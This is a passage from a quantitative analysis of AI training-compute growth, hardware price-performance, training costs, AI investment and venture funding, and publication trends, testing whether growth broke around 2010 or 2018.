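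No published analysis seems to have repeated the 2018 test with the new AlphaGo figures. Epoch AI's current page fits only a straight line, to 428 notable models, and cites the 2024 comparison as justification. The 2024 fits without the two Go programs are the best guide to the size of the slowdown. At their revised values, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master would rank fifth and tenth among the models published by the end of 2017, so including them should change those fits very little. The larger estimates of the slowdown depend on the old values for the Go programs and no longer have support.

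A rough check uses the compute of the tenth-largest model published by a given date, which is the threshold a new model must exceed to count as frontier. On Epoch AI's current list, it was 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at the end of 2012, 3.4 × 10²⁰ at the end of 2017, 4.4 × 10²⁰ at the end of 2018 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ at the end of 2024. The old AlphaGo estimates would barely change this threshold, because each of the two programs would count as one model however large it was.

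| Cut | Growth a year before the cut | Growth a year after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6.7× | 4.8× |
| End of 2018 | 5.1× | 6.0× |

Moving the cut by one year turns a slowdown into a speed-up, because the bar hardly rose in 2018. Lines fitted to all the year-end values, which depend less on single years, give growth of 6.6 times a year for 2012 to 2017 and 5.4 times a year for 2018 to 2024. The difference is just under two standard errors, which probably overstates the evidence for a slowdown because successive values of a running top ten are not independent.

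The largest runs give more support to a slowdown. In 2024 Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 and found that growth of four to five times a year roughly predicted the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4.2 times a year from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 gives 4.8 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released that month. Growth of 6.9 times a year, the frontier rate up to mid-2020, would have given 6 × 10²⁷. This compares only two record holders, so it is weak evidence about the models between them.

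It is harder to say whether growth changed again during the 2020s. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found too little data to tell. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives a single growth rate for frontier language models.

### Could growth have accelerated smoothly?

The remaining alternative is that growth sped up continuously, without a break, as Epoch AI suggested in 2024. The growth rate should then have risen both before and after 2010, whereas a single break in 2010 would leave it constant within each period.

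Epoch AI's hyperbolic fits cannot settle this, since they start in 2010 and leave out the decades in which most of the change took place. The hyperbola's much worse score among frontier models is also weak evidence, because frontier growth slowed and a hyperbola can only speed up. Still, a hyperbola that could flatten into a straight line would fit at least as well as the line and trail it by only about 4.5 points, the penalty for one extra parameter. The actual deficit was 37 points, which suggests that Epoch AI's version could not flatten that far or that the fitting procedure stopped early.

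The published slopes for the two periods allow a rough test on the whole record. In a hyperbola, log compute follows

log₁₀ *y*(*t*) = *a* − *α* · log₁₀(*t*\* − *t*)

where *t*\* is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. The growth rate in orders of magnitude a year is 0.434 · *α*/(*t*\* − *t*), which rises without limit as *t* approaches *t*\*. Suppose the curve must reproduce the average growth that Sevilla and colleagues found in both periods, 0.17 orders of magnitude a year for 1952 to 2009 and 0.65 from 2010 to early 2022. Then *α* is about 15.6 and *t*\* falls in late 2027.

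| Period | Doubling time on the hyperbola | Doubling time in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | 7.7 months | 5.3 months (3.9–8.5) |
| 2016–2022 | 4.4 months | 6.7 months (4.9–10.0) |

The hyperbola requires growth to keep accelerating through the deep learning years, but the data show no such acceleration. The second prediction falls slightly outside the interval for 2016 to 2022. By mid-2025 the curve is clearly wrong, since it predicts about 10²⁹ FLOP for an ordinary notable model, more than 200 times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Adding recent models to the fit could lower these predictions, but only by making the hyperbola straighter, which would remove the contrast around 2010 that it was meant to explain.

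A less extreme curve survives this test. Growth may have risen over several years and then levelled off. The kinked line from the first section can describe this with one more parameter, if a rounded corner replaces the sharp one:

log₁₀ *y*(*t*) = *a* + *g* · *t* + *c* · *s* · ln(1 + *e*^((*t* − *T*)/*s*))

Here *s*, in years, sets the width of the transition. As *s* approaches zero, the curve becomes a kink at *T*. With *s* = 2, the middle 80% of the change in slope takes almost nine years, for example from mid-2005 to early 2014 if *T* is the start of 2010. A transition this gradual would fit the gradual spread of GPU training.

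Such a transition is hard to distinguish from a kink with existing data. With a slope change of 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, the two curves differ most at *T*, by 0.48 × 2 × 0.69 = 0.67 orders of magnitude. The difference falls to 0.30 two years before or after *T*. Individual models scatter around their trend by about 1.6 orders of magnitude, so even if both trend lines were known exactly, the difference would reach two standard errors only with about 23 models at the centre of the transition. Epoch AI lists 18 models for the three years from 2010 to 2012, several from the same laboratory.

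### What a test on the whole series would need

Distinguishing a sharp break from a gradual acceleration first requires a dataset that runs from the 1950s to the present and uses one inclusion rule and one definition of training compute. Otherwise, the cost criterion, which adds expensive models only to recent years, or the uneven treatment of self-play could by itself create an apparent change in slope. The dataset most needs additional models from about 2003 to 2013, because the two trends differ only in those years. Models from before 1990 help to estimate the early slope but cannot show how it changed.

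The analyst would then fit a straight line, a kink, a rounded corner and a hyperbola to the same points, with candidate dates beginning well before 2010. The comparison should also include a model with two breaks, estimated together, because a slowdown around 2018 could make a rounded corner look better than it is. For frontier models, the analyst has to select the top ten within each simulated dataset, so that the p-values reflect any bend that the selection rule creates.

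A further check would be to fit each shape to models published up to 2015 and compare its forecasts with what developers trained over the next ten years. Epoch AI's random cross-validation does not test forecasts in this way. A curve that keeps accelerating will overshoot. A kink and a completed transition will give similar forecasts, so the check would not show whether the change around 2010 was sudden, but a forecaster who needs only the current growth rate can leave that question open.

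## Chips and spending behind the compute break

Whatever the exact shape of the change around 2010, researchers began to put far more computation into each model. Training compute is the product of two quantities:

training compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, so the growth rates of the two factors, in OOMs a year, add up to the growth rate of compute. The growth rate of spending is therefore the growth rate of compute minus the rate of hardware improvement.

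### Spending per run, by subtraction

Hardware progress is usually measured by price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI cites an AI Impacts series in which the price-performance of CPUs has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or 0.130 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, or 0.170 OOMs a year. The difference of 0.04 OOMs implies that spending per run grew about 10% a year. Over a decade, compute rose about 50-fold, a factor of 20 from better hardware multiplied by a factor of 2.5 from higher spending. The early compute slope has a standard error of 0.027, so the data are also consistent with no growth in spending.

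For the later period, Epoch AI found that price-performance across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 doubled every 2.46 years, a growth rate of 0.122 OOMs a year. Compute grew by 0.645 OOMs a year, which leaves 0.52 OOMs a year for growth in spending, or a factor of 3.3 annually. Over a decade at these rates, better price-performance would multiply compute by 17 and higher spending by about 170,000.

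The answer could depend on which hardware series is used. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing improved by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, faster than in the first series. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that performance per dollar rose 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, the less precise number format common in AI. The fastest earlier GPU estimate in Epoch AI's review, a doubling every 1.5 years, came from the Median Group, which later corrected errors in its data.

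| Hardware before 2010 | Hardware after 2010 | Spending before, OOMs a year | Spending after, OOMs a year | Hardware's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs since 1940 (0.130) | Epoch AI, all GPUs (0.122) | 0.04 | 0.52 | −2% |
| Nordhaus (0.190) | Epoch AI, all GPUs (0.122) | −0.02 | 0.52 | −14% |
| CPUs since 1940 (0.130) | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit (0.149) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 4% |
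| CPUs since 1940 (0.130) | Median Group (0.200) | 0.04 | 0.45 | 15% |

Spending accounts for at least 85% of the speed-up in every row. A negative hardware share means that hardware improved more slowly after 2010 than before, and spending made up the difference.

### What the cost estimates measure

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates the training cost of 124 individual systems published between June 2009 and July 2022. It divides each system's training compute by the operations a dollar could buy, assuming that developers replace a GPU after two years and run it at 35% of peak speed. Cost grew by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.45 to 0.57), and the fitted line rose from 2 cents to $80,000. Because the prices come from the trend for all GPUs, this growth rate is nearly the growth rate of training compute minus that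 of operations per dollar.

A second method used the prices of the actual Nvidia GPUs that trained 48 of the systems, and gave a growth rate of 0.44 OOMs a year (0.34 to 0.52). Epoch AI attributes the difference between the two estimates to the smaller sample. Both series begin in 2009, so neither can show a break in spending at 2010, and the subtraction is the only evidence that spending was flat before then.

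The two-cent figure is the price of the share of a GPU's working life that the run used, and no laboratory could have bought a run for that amount. AlexNet used two GPUs for about five and a half days, or 0.75% of a two-year life, so on this accounting it cost less than a hundredth of the two cards' price.

Whether to count a share of the hardware's price or all of it matters more for large models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million counting only energy and the value its chips lost during training, and at $800 million counting the full price of the hardware. But the two measures grew at almost the same rate, 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) for the first and 2.5 times for the second, so the choice hardly affects a test of the slope.

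Frontier compute has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, and the cost study assumes that hardware improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.4, a year. At those rates, spending should have roughly tripled each year. The study found that it grew by a factor of about 2.9 a year for models trained on GPUs. The lower figure of 2.4 includes models trained on Google's TPU chips, which are not sold and whose production costs the researchers had to estimate.

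Epoch AI's 2023 study found much slower growth in training costs for large-scale systems, at 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year (0.1 to 0.4). That fit began with the AlphaGo programs and used older, very high estimates of their compute. Epoch AI warned at the time that these outliers made later systems look less extreme. The 2016–2023 growth rate of 2.4 times a year (0.38 OOMs) is the better guide.

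### Did hardware speed up around 2010?

GPU price data are poorly suited to testing for a break around 2010 because they start too late. Epoch AI excluded GPUs from before 2006. These were not built for general-purpose computing, and most of their data sheets did not list speed in FLOP per second. That leaves only four years of data before 2010, and Epoch AI fitted a single line to the whole period.

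Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted single trends to data on 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic rose 31% a year, at prices not adjusted for inflation. The 16-bit series jumps, but in 2016 and 2017, when Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers and then Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. The two additions together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. A tenfold jump in the middle of an 18-year window adds about 0.08 OOMs a year to a fitted slope. 16-bit speed for each year's best chip grew 69% a year on the fitted trend, or 0.23 OOMs, so this one-off gain may account for roughly a third of the growth.

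Chip performance per dollar has improved faster recently. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 49% a year after inflation between early 2023 and the end of 2025 for the average AI chip, weighted by spending. That is still only 0.17 OOMs a year, a third of the growth rate of spending.

For a comparison outside AI, CPU prices are cleaner than the Top500 list of supercomputers. A supercomputer's speed depends on its budget, and recent entries share the hardware that AI runs on, with GPUs in all five of the fastest machines on the June 2025 list. The fall in CPU prices shows no speed-up. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) matched scores from SPEC, an industry-standard benchmark, to prices collected from the web, and found that the cost of computation kept falling quickly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

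The date of that slowdown is less certain than its direction. Hampton (2023) introduced the same working paper in *Twenty first century progress in computing* and described a slight slowdown around 2010. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *21st century progress in computing*, says that the decline "has slowed since 2010, but not earlier". Either date counts against the idea that growth in training compute sped up because progress in computing in general did.

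The real trend breaks in computing came long before deep learning. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus places the major one around the Second World War.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

An analyst can also split the growth of compute into growth in the number of chips, their speed and the training time. OpenAI gave typical ranges for two periods, and the midpoints of those ranges (on a logarithmic scale) give a rough split of the growth from one period to the other.

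| | 2012–2014 | 2014–2016 | Increase between midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per run | 1–8 | 10–100 | 11× |
| Speed per GPU, trillion operations a second | 1–2 | 5–10 | 5× |
| Compute, petaflop/s-days | 0.001–0.1 | 0.1–10 | 100× |

More and faster chips together increased compute 56-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for longer runs and better use of the chips. By this estimate, the number of GPUs accounts for about half of the growth in orders of magnitude.

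Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of three factors behind the growth in training compute for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, training time 1.53 times and chip speed 1.41 times, so they account for about 41%, 33% and 27% of the growth. Multiplying the three rates gives compute growth of 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times measured directly, because some models lack data on some factors. For models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3 times a year. When the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the share from the number of chips rises to 48%.

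These shares do not translate directly into hardware progress and spending, since a faster chip may also cost more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of the best Nvidia datacenter GPU rose 23% a year while its 16-bit speed rose 69%. In orders of magnitude, price grew about 39% as much as speed, so higher prices account for a good part of what looks like better hardware.

The estimated growth in chip numbers also depends on the starting model. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* counts from the 800 GPUs of Google's neural architecture search to the 16,384 that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, a growth rate of about 1.5 times a year. But the 2016 run divided its GPUs among 12,800 separate small networks. Counting from AlexNet's two GPUs gives a rate of 2.1 times a year. On that count, the increase in chips accounts for 3.9 of the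 7.9 OOMs of compute growth between AlexNet and Llama 3.1 405B, again about half.

### Why spending took off

Three explanations are on offer, and they can all be partly right.

The simplest explanation is the move to graphics chips (GPUs). Training on GPUs was 10 to 20 times faster, so if a GPU cost about as much as the processor it replaced, the switch raised operations per dollar by 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). A series that covers only CPUs or only GPUs omits this gain, so subtracting the hardware trend in such a series from compute growth counts the gain as spending. By early 2022, training compute was about 5.7 OOMs above the extended pre-2010 trend, so the gain accounts for about a fifth of the excess. The switch would also cause a one-time jump in the level of compute, or a few years of fast growth if laboratories switched gradually, after which growth would return to its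 old rate.

Epoch AI conjectures that developers had spare hardware until about 2018 and began to use it up once they saw that larger networks gave better results. Epoch AI calls this a "compute overhang" and says it is not confident in the account.

The cost figures fit the conjecture, since a field whose typical run used a few cents' worth of GPU time had plenty of room to use more. Nordhaus's estimates suggest how the surplus could have built up. He put progress in computing at under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and at about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. If training compute kept to its steady early trend after 1980, the value of the computing in a typical run had fallen about 60-fold by 2001. Few models are on record from those years, so the steady trend is an assumption, and the fall could have been much smaller.

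OpenAI says earlier researchers were limited by how much compute they could use and how much they were willing to spend on larger experiments. It argues that from 2014 to 2016, the usual way of using many chips, giving each one a different batch of examples, brought diminishing returns. Much larger batches, architecture search and faster connections between chips then raised the limit on usable compute. Under this explanation, researchers before 2010 could not use spare computing power because they did not yet know how to turn it into better results.

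Developers became willing to spend much more on hardware. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware used for GPT-4 five years later cost about $800 million, at least 80 times as much.

### Catch-up or lasting change

In a one-off catch-up, compute grows quickly until developers are using all they can get, and then growth slows to the pace of hardware improvement, about 1.3 to 1.5 times a year. A lasting change in the growth rate involves no such slowdown. The frontier slowdown around 2018 only partly resembles the end of a catch-up, because growth fell to about four times a year and stayed far above the pace of hardware. If laboratories did use up a surplus of idle GPUs by 2018, something else kept spending growing. The data so far are also consistent with a second, longer catch-up,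 in which companies approach the limit of what they can fund.

Records from before 2010 would help to separate the explanations. If laboratories in 2005 typically trained for a few days and then left their machines idle, they had surplus compute, but runs that filled the available machines for months would suggest that budgets were the limit. Retraining networks from the early 2000s on their original data with 100 times the compute could test OpenAI's point about usable compute. If the results barely improve, more spending at the time would have made little difference.

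The most useful series for the years since 2010 is the largest training run's share of all AI computing. Frontier language models have used about five times more compute each year, while new computing capacity worldwide grows 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. At those rates the share doubles annually. Because it cannot exceed one, part of the current growth in training compute must be temporary catch-up, and when the catch-up ends depends on how large the share is now.

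Training time will probably reach a limit first. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. On the current trend, developers would reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). They could compensate with more chips. Otherwise, based on Epoch AI's split, growth in frontier training compute would fall from 4.2 to about 2.7 times a year, still well above the 1.5 times of the decades before 2010.

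## Investment, corporate research spending and venture funding

Training runs take only part of the money that goes into AI. Investors also fund start-ups, companies buy one another, and technology firms pay for their own laboratories and data centres. Most data series on this money begin in 2012 or later, too late to test for a break in 2010. The one long series, on American venture funding, has no public yearly values.

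### Who counts the money

The figures come from commercial databases of deals. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index uses one called Quid, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives worldwide "corporate investment" from 2013, the sum of private investment, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes and public share offerings. The OECD counts only venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. Its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* covers nearly 85,000 deals since 2012, from the database Preqin. PitchBook's *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends* (2025) gives its own worldwide venture figures from 2015.

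Two older editions of the AI Index cover earlier years. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019) includes worldwide start-up funding from 2010, and AI Index (2018) charts venture funding of American AI start-ups from 1995 to 2017.

| Series | First year | Coverage | What makes a company an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2018 edition | 1995 | US venture funding | Listed under one of 14 AI-related categories in the start-up directory Crunchbase |
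| AI Index, 2019 edition | 2010 | Start-up funding worldwide | An AI company that has raised more than $400,000 |
| OECD | 2012 | Venture funding worldwide | Preqin's categories, plus keywords in the description of the firm |
| Stanford HAI | 2013 | All corporate investment worldwide | For private investment, an AI company that has raised more than $1.5 million |
| PitchBook | 2015 | Venture funding worldwide | PitchBook's own classification |

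Estimates of AI investment depend heavily on what each source counts. For 2018, the 2019 AI Index puts start-up funding at $40.4 billion, while PitchBook puts venture funding at $65.7 billion. Chapman (2019), in *VCs Plowed a Record $9.3 Billion Into AI Startups Last Year*, reports a count several times smaller from the consultancy PwC and the data company CB Insights, though it may cover American companies only. The gaps remain in the 2025 figures. The OECD puts that year's venture funding of generative AI companies (makers of systems that produce text, images and similar content) at $35.3 billion, while Stanford HAI puts private investment in them at $170.9 billion. For China, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reprints an OECD total of $276 billion in AI venture capital from 2012 to 2024, about twice the $131.8 billion of private investment that Stanford HAI gives for 2013 to 2025.

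An analyst can therefore compare growth rates between these series but should never join them, because the join would create a jump that would show up as a level break in a statistical test.

### Corporate investment since 2013

| Year | Corporate AI investment, $ billion | Change on the year | Private investment alone, $ billion | PitchBook venture funding, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | | | |
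| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% | | |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% | | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% | | 28.2 |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% | | 37.5 |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | 43.1 | 65.7 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 145.4 | 163.0 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 113.0 | 113.5 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 104.3 | 95.8 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | 151.5 | 145.3 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | 344.7 | 114.6 (first half) |

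The first three columns of figures come from Stanford HAI. A log-linear fit to all 13 values of corporate investment gives growth of 35% a year. US consumer prices rose by a little under 3% a year over the period, so inflation accounts for only a small part of this growth.

Thirteen data points are enough for a crude Chow test. The table gives the *F* statistic for a split at every date that leaves at least three years on each side.

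| Last year of the early line | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 9.3 |

For a single date chosen in advance, the 5% critical value is 4.26. The test detects no break around 2017. The largest value comes from splitting after 2022, at the edge of the search, where the later line has three points. Its ordinary p-value is 0.006, or 0.05 after a cautious correction that multiplies it by the eight dates tried. Even the corrected value overstates the evidence for a break because the errors are correlated, with investment above its trend from 2018 to 2022 and below it in 2023 and 2024.

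A split after 2022 mostly reflects the end of the boom of 2020 and 2021 and is not evidence of a lasting acceleration. The later line rises 70% a year, compared with 45% for the early line, but it starts at about half the level the early line had reached.

The 2025 surge in investment looks less like a new phase when compared with the whole record. A line fitted to 2013–2024 predicts $574 billion for 2025, and the actual figure was $582 billion. Investment had fallen well below its trend, and the 2025 increase returned it to that trend.

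The yearly changes show no clear break either. Average growth was 32% a year up to 2016 and 37% a year afterwards. Growth stayed between 30% and 59% every year up to 2019 but has since ranged from −30% to +130%. With twelve yearly changes that vary this much, the 95% interval for average growth is 9% to 69% a year, so a moderate slope break anywhere in the period could go undetected.

Corporate investment is also an odd measure of effort in AI because it includes acquisitions, in which the buyer pays the previous owners and the money need not add anything to research. Acquisitions made up $175 billion of the 2021 total and $214 billion of the 2025 total. Private investment rose 27% in 2020 while the total more than doubled, so almost all of that year's increase came from the other categories. Private investment is closer to what a reader probably has in mind. It grew 23% a year from 2018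 to 2024 and 128% in 2025.

Only part of the 2025 rise came from a few giant deals. Stanford HAI counts 28 deals above $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024, including OpenAI's $40 billion round. But the number of deals of all sizes rose 56%, from 3,538 to 5,505, and the average size rose 46%, so the two contributed about equally. Average deal size mattered more over a longer period. PitchBook's figures for 2015 to 2024 show funding growing 25% a year and the number of deals only 10%, from 2,700 to 6,357. The 2024 number was below the 7,175 deals of 2020. Growth in the number of deals stopped after the boom, whereas funding in dollars had nearly recovered by 2024.

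### AI's share of all venture funding

Venture funding rises and falls with interest rates and stock markets, regardless of what happens in AI. It reached a record of about $200 billion a quarter at the end of 2021, according to the OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs*. Dividing AI funding by total venture funding removes both these swings and inflation, so AI's share is a better series for a break test than the dollar amounts.

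In the OECD data, AI venture funding rose from $8.3 billion in 2012 to $257.3 billion in 2021, fell to $123.6 billion in 2023 and returned to $258.7 billion in 2025. AI's share of all venture funding was 61% in 2025, up from 30% in 2022. Ara's *AI already accounts for more than 60% of global investment in 'start-ups'* (2026) reports matching shares from PwC and the technology conference South Summit, as well as shares of 13% for 2012 and 32% for 2021.

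AI's share of funding cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing at a constant rate. The ratio of AI funding to all other funding has no upper limit, and its logarithm suits a linear fit.

| Year | AI share, current figures | AI dollars per dollar of other venture funding | AI share, OECD study of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13% | 0.15 | 3% |
| 2016 | | | 15% |
| 2020 | | | 21% |
| 2021 | 32% | 0.47 | |
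| 2022 | 30% | 0.43 | |
| 2025 | 61% | 1.54 | |

On current figures the ratio grew 14% a year from 2012 to 2021 and 53% a year from 2022 to 2025. This is the clearest sign of a late break in any of the investment data, and its timing fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but four annual figures are too few for a test. The ratio was higher in 2025 than in 2021 mainly because funding for other start-ups fell. AI firms raised almost exactly the same amount in both years, while total venture funding fell about 47%, according to the OECD. This implies that funding for everything except AI dropped from about $550 billion to $168 billion.

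Very large deals inflate the share too. The five largest AI deals of 2025 brought in nearly $63 billion. Without them, AI's share would have been 54%, and the ratio would have grown 39% a year since 2022, still far faster than before. Deals above $100 million made up 73% of AI funding. AI firms raised about $70 billion in smaller deals, which is 29% of all venture funding after subtracting only AI's large deals. Subtracting other start-ups' large deals as well would raise that share, but the published data do not show by how much.

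A second estimate, from PitchBook, puts AI at 52.7% of venture funding in 2025 but only 31.4% of deals, according to GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*. The typical AI deal is small; the OECD's median for 2025 is $5 million.

### Relabelled firms and revised data

The last column of the table comes from *AI Start-Ups Attracted Over 21 Percent of the World's Venture Capital* (2022), in which ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarises a 2021 OECD study. That study put AI's share of venture capital in 2012 at about 3%, less than a quarter of the current figure for that year.

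The revision would change the result of a break test. In the older figures, the ratio of AI funding to other funding grew 55% a year from 2012 to 2016 and 11% a year from 2016 to 2020, which looks like a rapid take-off just after AlexNet followed by a slowdown. The current figures start so much higher that the take-off disappears, and growth averages 14% a year over the whole period to 2021.

The likely cause is a wider definition. An OECD methodological note, *Preqin data*, says that the estimates now cover "AI and data firms". It also warns that Preqin often adds deals retroactively, particularly small ones, and that the concepts its algorithm associates with AI may change over time. Classifying firms by keyword can also inflate the estimates. A firm that sold "big data" tools in 2014 may call itself an AI company in 2025, and if the database holds only the current description, every round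 the firm ever raised counts as AI funding. This inflates the figures for early years, while firms that adopt the label to attract investors inflate those for recent years.

The 2018 AI Index is the only edition to measure this mislabelling directly. Its staff checked a random sample of 109 companies on their list and found that 62% developed AI systems, while the other 38% probably only used them. Nobody has repeated the check on data from later years, when companies were much more tempted to adopt the AI label. An analyst could reduce the error by identifying AI firms from descriptions written at the time of each deal, such as old copies of company websites, though the work would be tedious.

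### Evidence from before 2012

The US venture series beginning in 1995 is the only one that could show a break around 2010, but Sand Hill Econometrics compiled it from a proprietary database and the AI Index could not release the yearly data. Published summaries give a few figures. AI venture funding grew 4.5-fold from 2013 to 2017, or 46% a year, while all venture funding grew 2.08-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the general growth in venture funding therefore accounts for about half of the growth in AI funding.

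Stanford News (2017) reports that the first AI Index, published that year, found venture investment in AI had grown sixfold since 2000. Computerworld's *Stanford AI Index finds rapid technical progress, industry growth* puts the level reached at about $3.3 billion a year, which implies about $0.55 billion in 2000. If both editions used the same series, working back from $3.3 billion at 46% a year gives a 2013 level of $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion, depending on whether the first edition's data ended in 2016 or 2017. Growth from 2000 to 2013 would then have been only 2% to 5% a year.

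Growth in American AI venture funding very probably sped up a lot at some point, but a break in 2004, 2010 or 2013 would fit these few data points equally well. The year 2000 was the peak of the dot-com bubble, so measuring from it makes growth over the next 13 years look slow, and those years contain a crash, a recovery and a financial crisis. The company list probably makes growth since 2000 look faster than it was. Sand Hill identified AI firms through Crunchbase, which dates only from 2007, and only 1,096 of its 4,477 AI companies matched the venture database. An AI start-up that failed in 2002 is unlikely to be on the list, so funding in 2000 was probably higher than the series shows.

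Counts of start-ups suggest a smaller change. The number of active AI start-ups in the United States rose 14-fold between 2000 and 2017, which is 17% or 18% a year. From January 2015 to January 2018 it rose 28% a year, compared with 9% for all start-ups.

Hiring data also start too late to test for a break around 2010. The 2019 AI Index's data on job postings begin in that year. *HAI Institute's latest AI Index Report*, a summary of the 2019 edition, puts AI's share of US job postings at 0.3% in 2012 and 0.8% in 2019, an increase of about 15% a year. Computerworld, using data from two job sites, reports much faster growth, with openings that require AI skills rising 4.5-fold in about four years from 2013. The 2019 AI Index attributes such disagreements partly to differences in how job sites tag AI jobs, and notes that official labour statistics did not yet identify AI occupations.

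Government money is harder still to trace. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state-run investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI firms between 2013 and 2025, so private figures alone miss a large part of what China spends. But the estimate is a single total for 24 years, so it does not show when the spending sped up. No yearly series of government AI budgets appears to span 2010. Agencies funded speech recognition, robotics and machine translation for decades, and an analyst building such a series would have to decide grant by grant which projects count as AI.

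### Research budgets and data centres

Much of the important work around 2012 took place inside large companies, and deal databases don't include it. Totals for corporate investment count the price Google paid for the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, but not what Google later spent on running it. The sums involved are large. The OECD cites experimental estimates that AI-related investment by companies and governments in the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, more than twice the venture funding that AI firms received worldwide that year.

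Large technology companies have published their total research spending for decades but seldom report AI spending separately, so a break in the totals around 2010 could equally well come from smartphones or cloud computing. More detailed figures from Epoch AI in Stanford HAI's report divide part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing spending between research and running models for customers, but they begin in 2022.

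Capital spending, which pays for data centres, chips and buildings, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend 77% more in 2026. The plans have since grown, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that Amazon alone expected to spend $220 billion that year.

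Growth of 77% is close to what Epoch AI's hardware figures imply. New computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar is rising 49% a year, so spending on AI chips should be growing by nearly 70% a year. The similar growth rates suggest that AI now drives most of the increase in capital spending.

Capital spending is not a measure of AI research. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and all four companies build data centres for ordinary cloud customers. Much of the AI hardware runs existing models for users instead of training new ones. Capital spending also overlaps with private investment, so adding the two counts some dollars twice. For example, OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and signed a $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle in September, so money from investors becomes the revenue of a cloud provider, which spends it on data centres.

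## Publications, conference attendance and researcher numbers

Bibliographic databases include AI papers from as far back as the 1950s, so publication counts, unlike most investment data, show the trend before 2010. However, the counts depend on which papers are classified as AI, and that choice can alter the trend as much as a change in research can. Published dates for the trend break in research output range from 2001 to 2013.

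### Four dates for the turn

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, searched Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, for AI keywords. They sorted 95,840 journal articles and books from 1990 to 2015 into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that reason by explicit rules), learning (neural networks and other methods that find patterns in data) and general AI. In their charts, learning publications increase faster than those in the other fields, particularly after 2009.

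The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2019), a United Nations agency, counted more than 340,000 AI-related patent applications and 1.6 million scientific papers since the 1950s. It dates the boom in papers to around 2001 and the upsurge in patent applications to about 12 years later.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, studied computer science papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Deep learning's share of these papers rose from 3% before 2012, the year AlexNet appeared, to 15% afterwards.

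| Series | Date of the turn | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, WIPO | about 2001 | Start of the boom in papers |
| Learning papers, Cockburn and colleagues | 2009 | Inspection of charts |
| Deep learning's share of computer science papers, Klinger and colleagues | 2012 | Publication of AlexNet |
| AI patent applications, WIPO | about 2013 | Start of the upsurge |

Neither Cockburn and colleagues nor Klinger and colleagues ran a break test. The dates need not conflict, because the total number of AI papers could have begun to boom in 2001 without the field's composition shifting towards learning until 2009.

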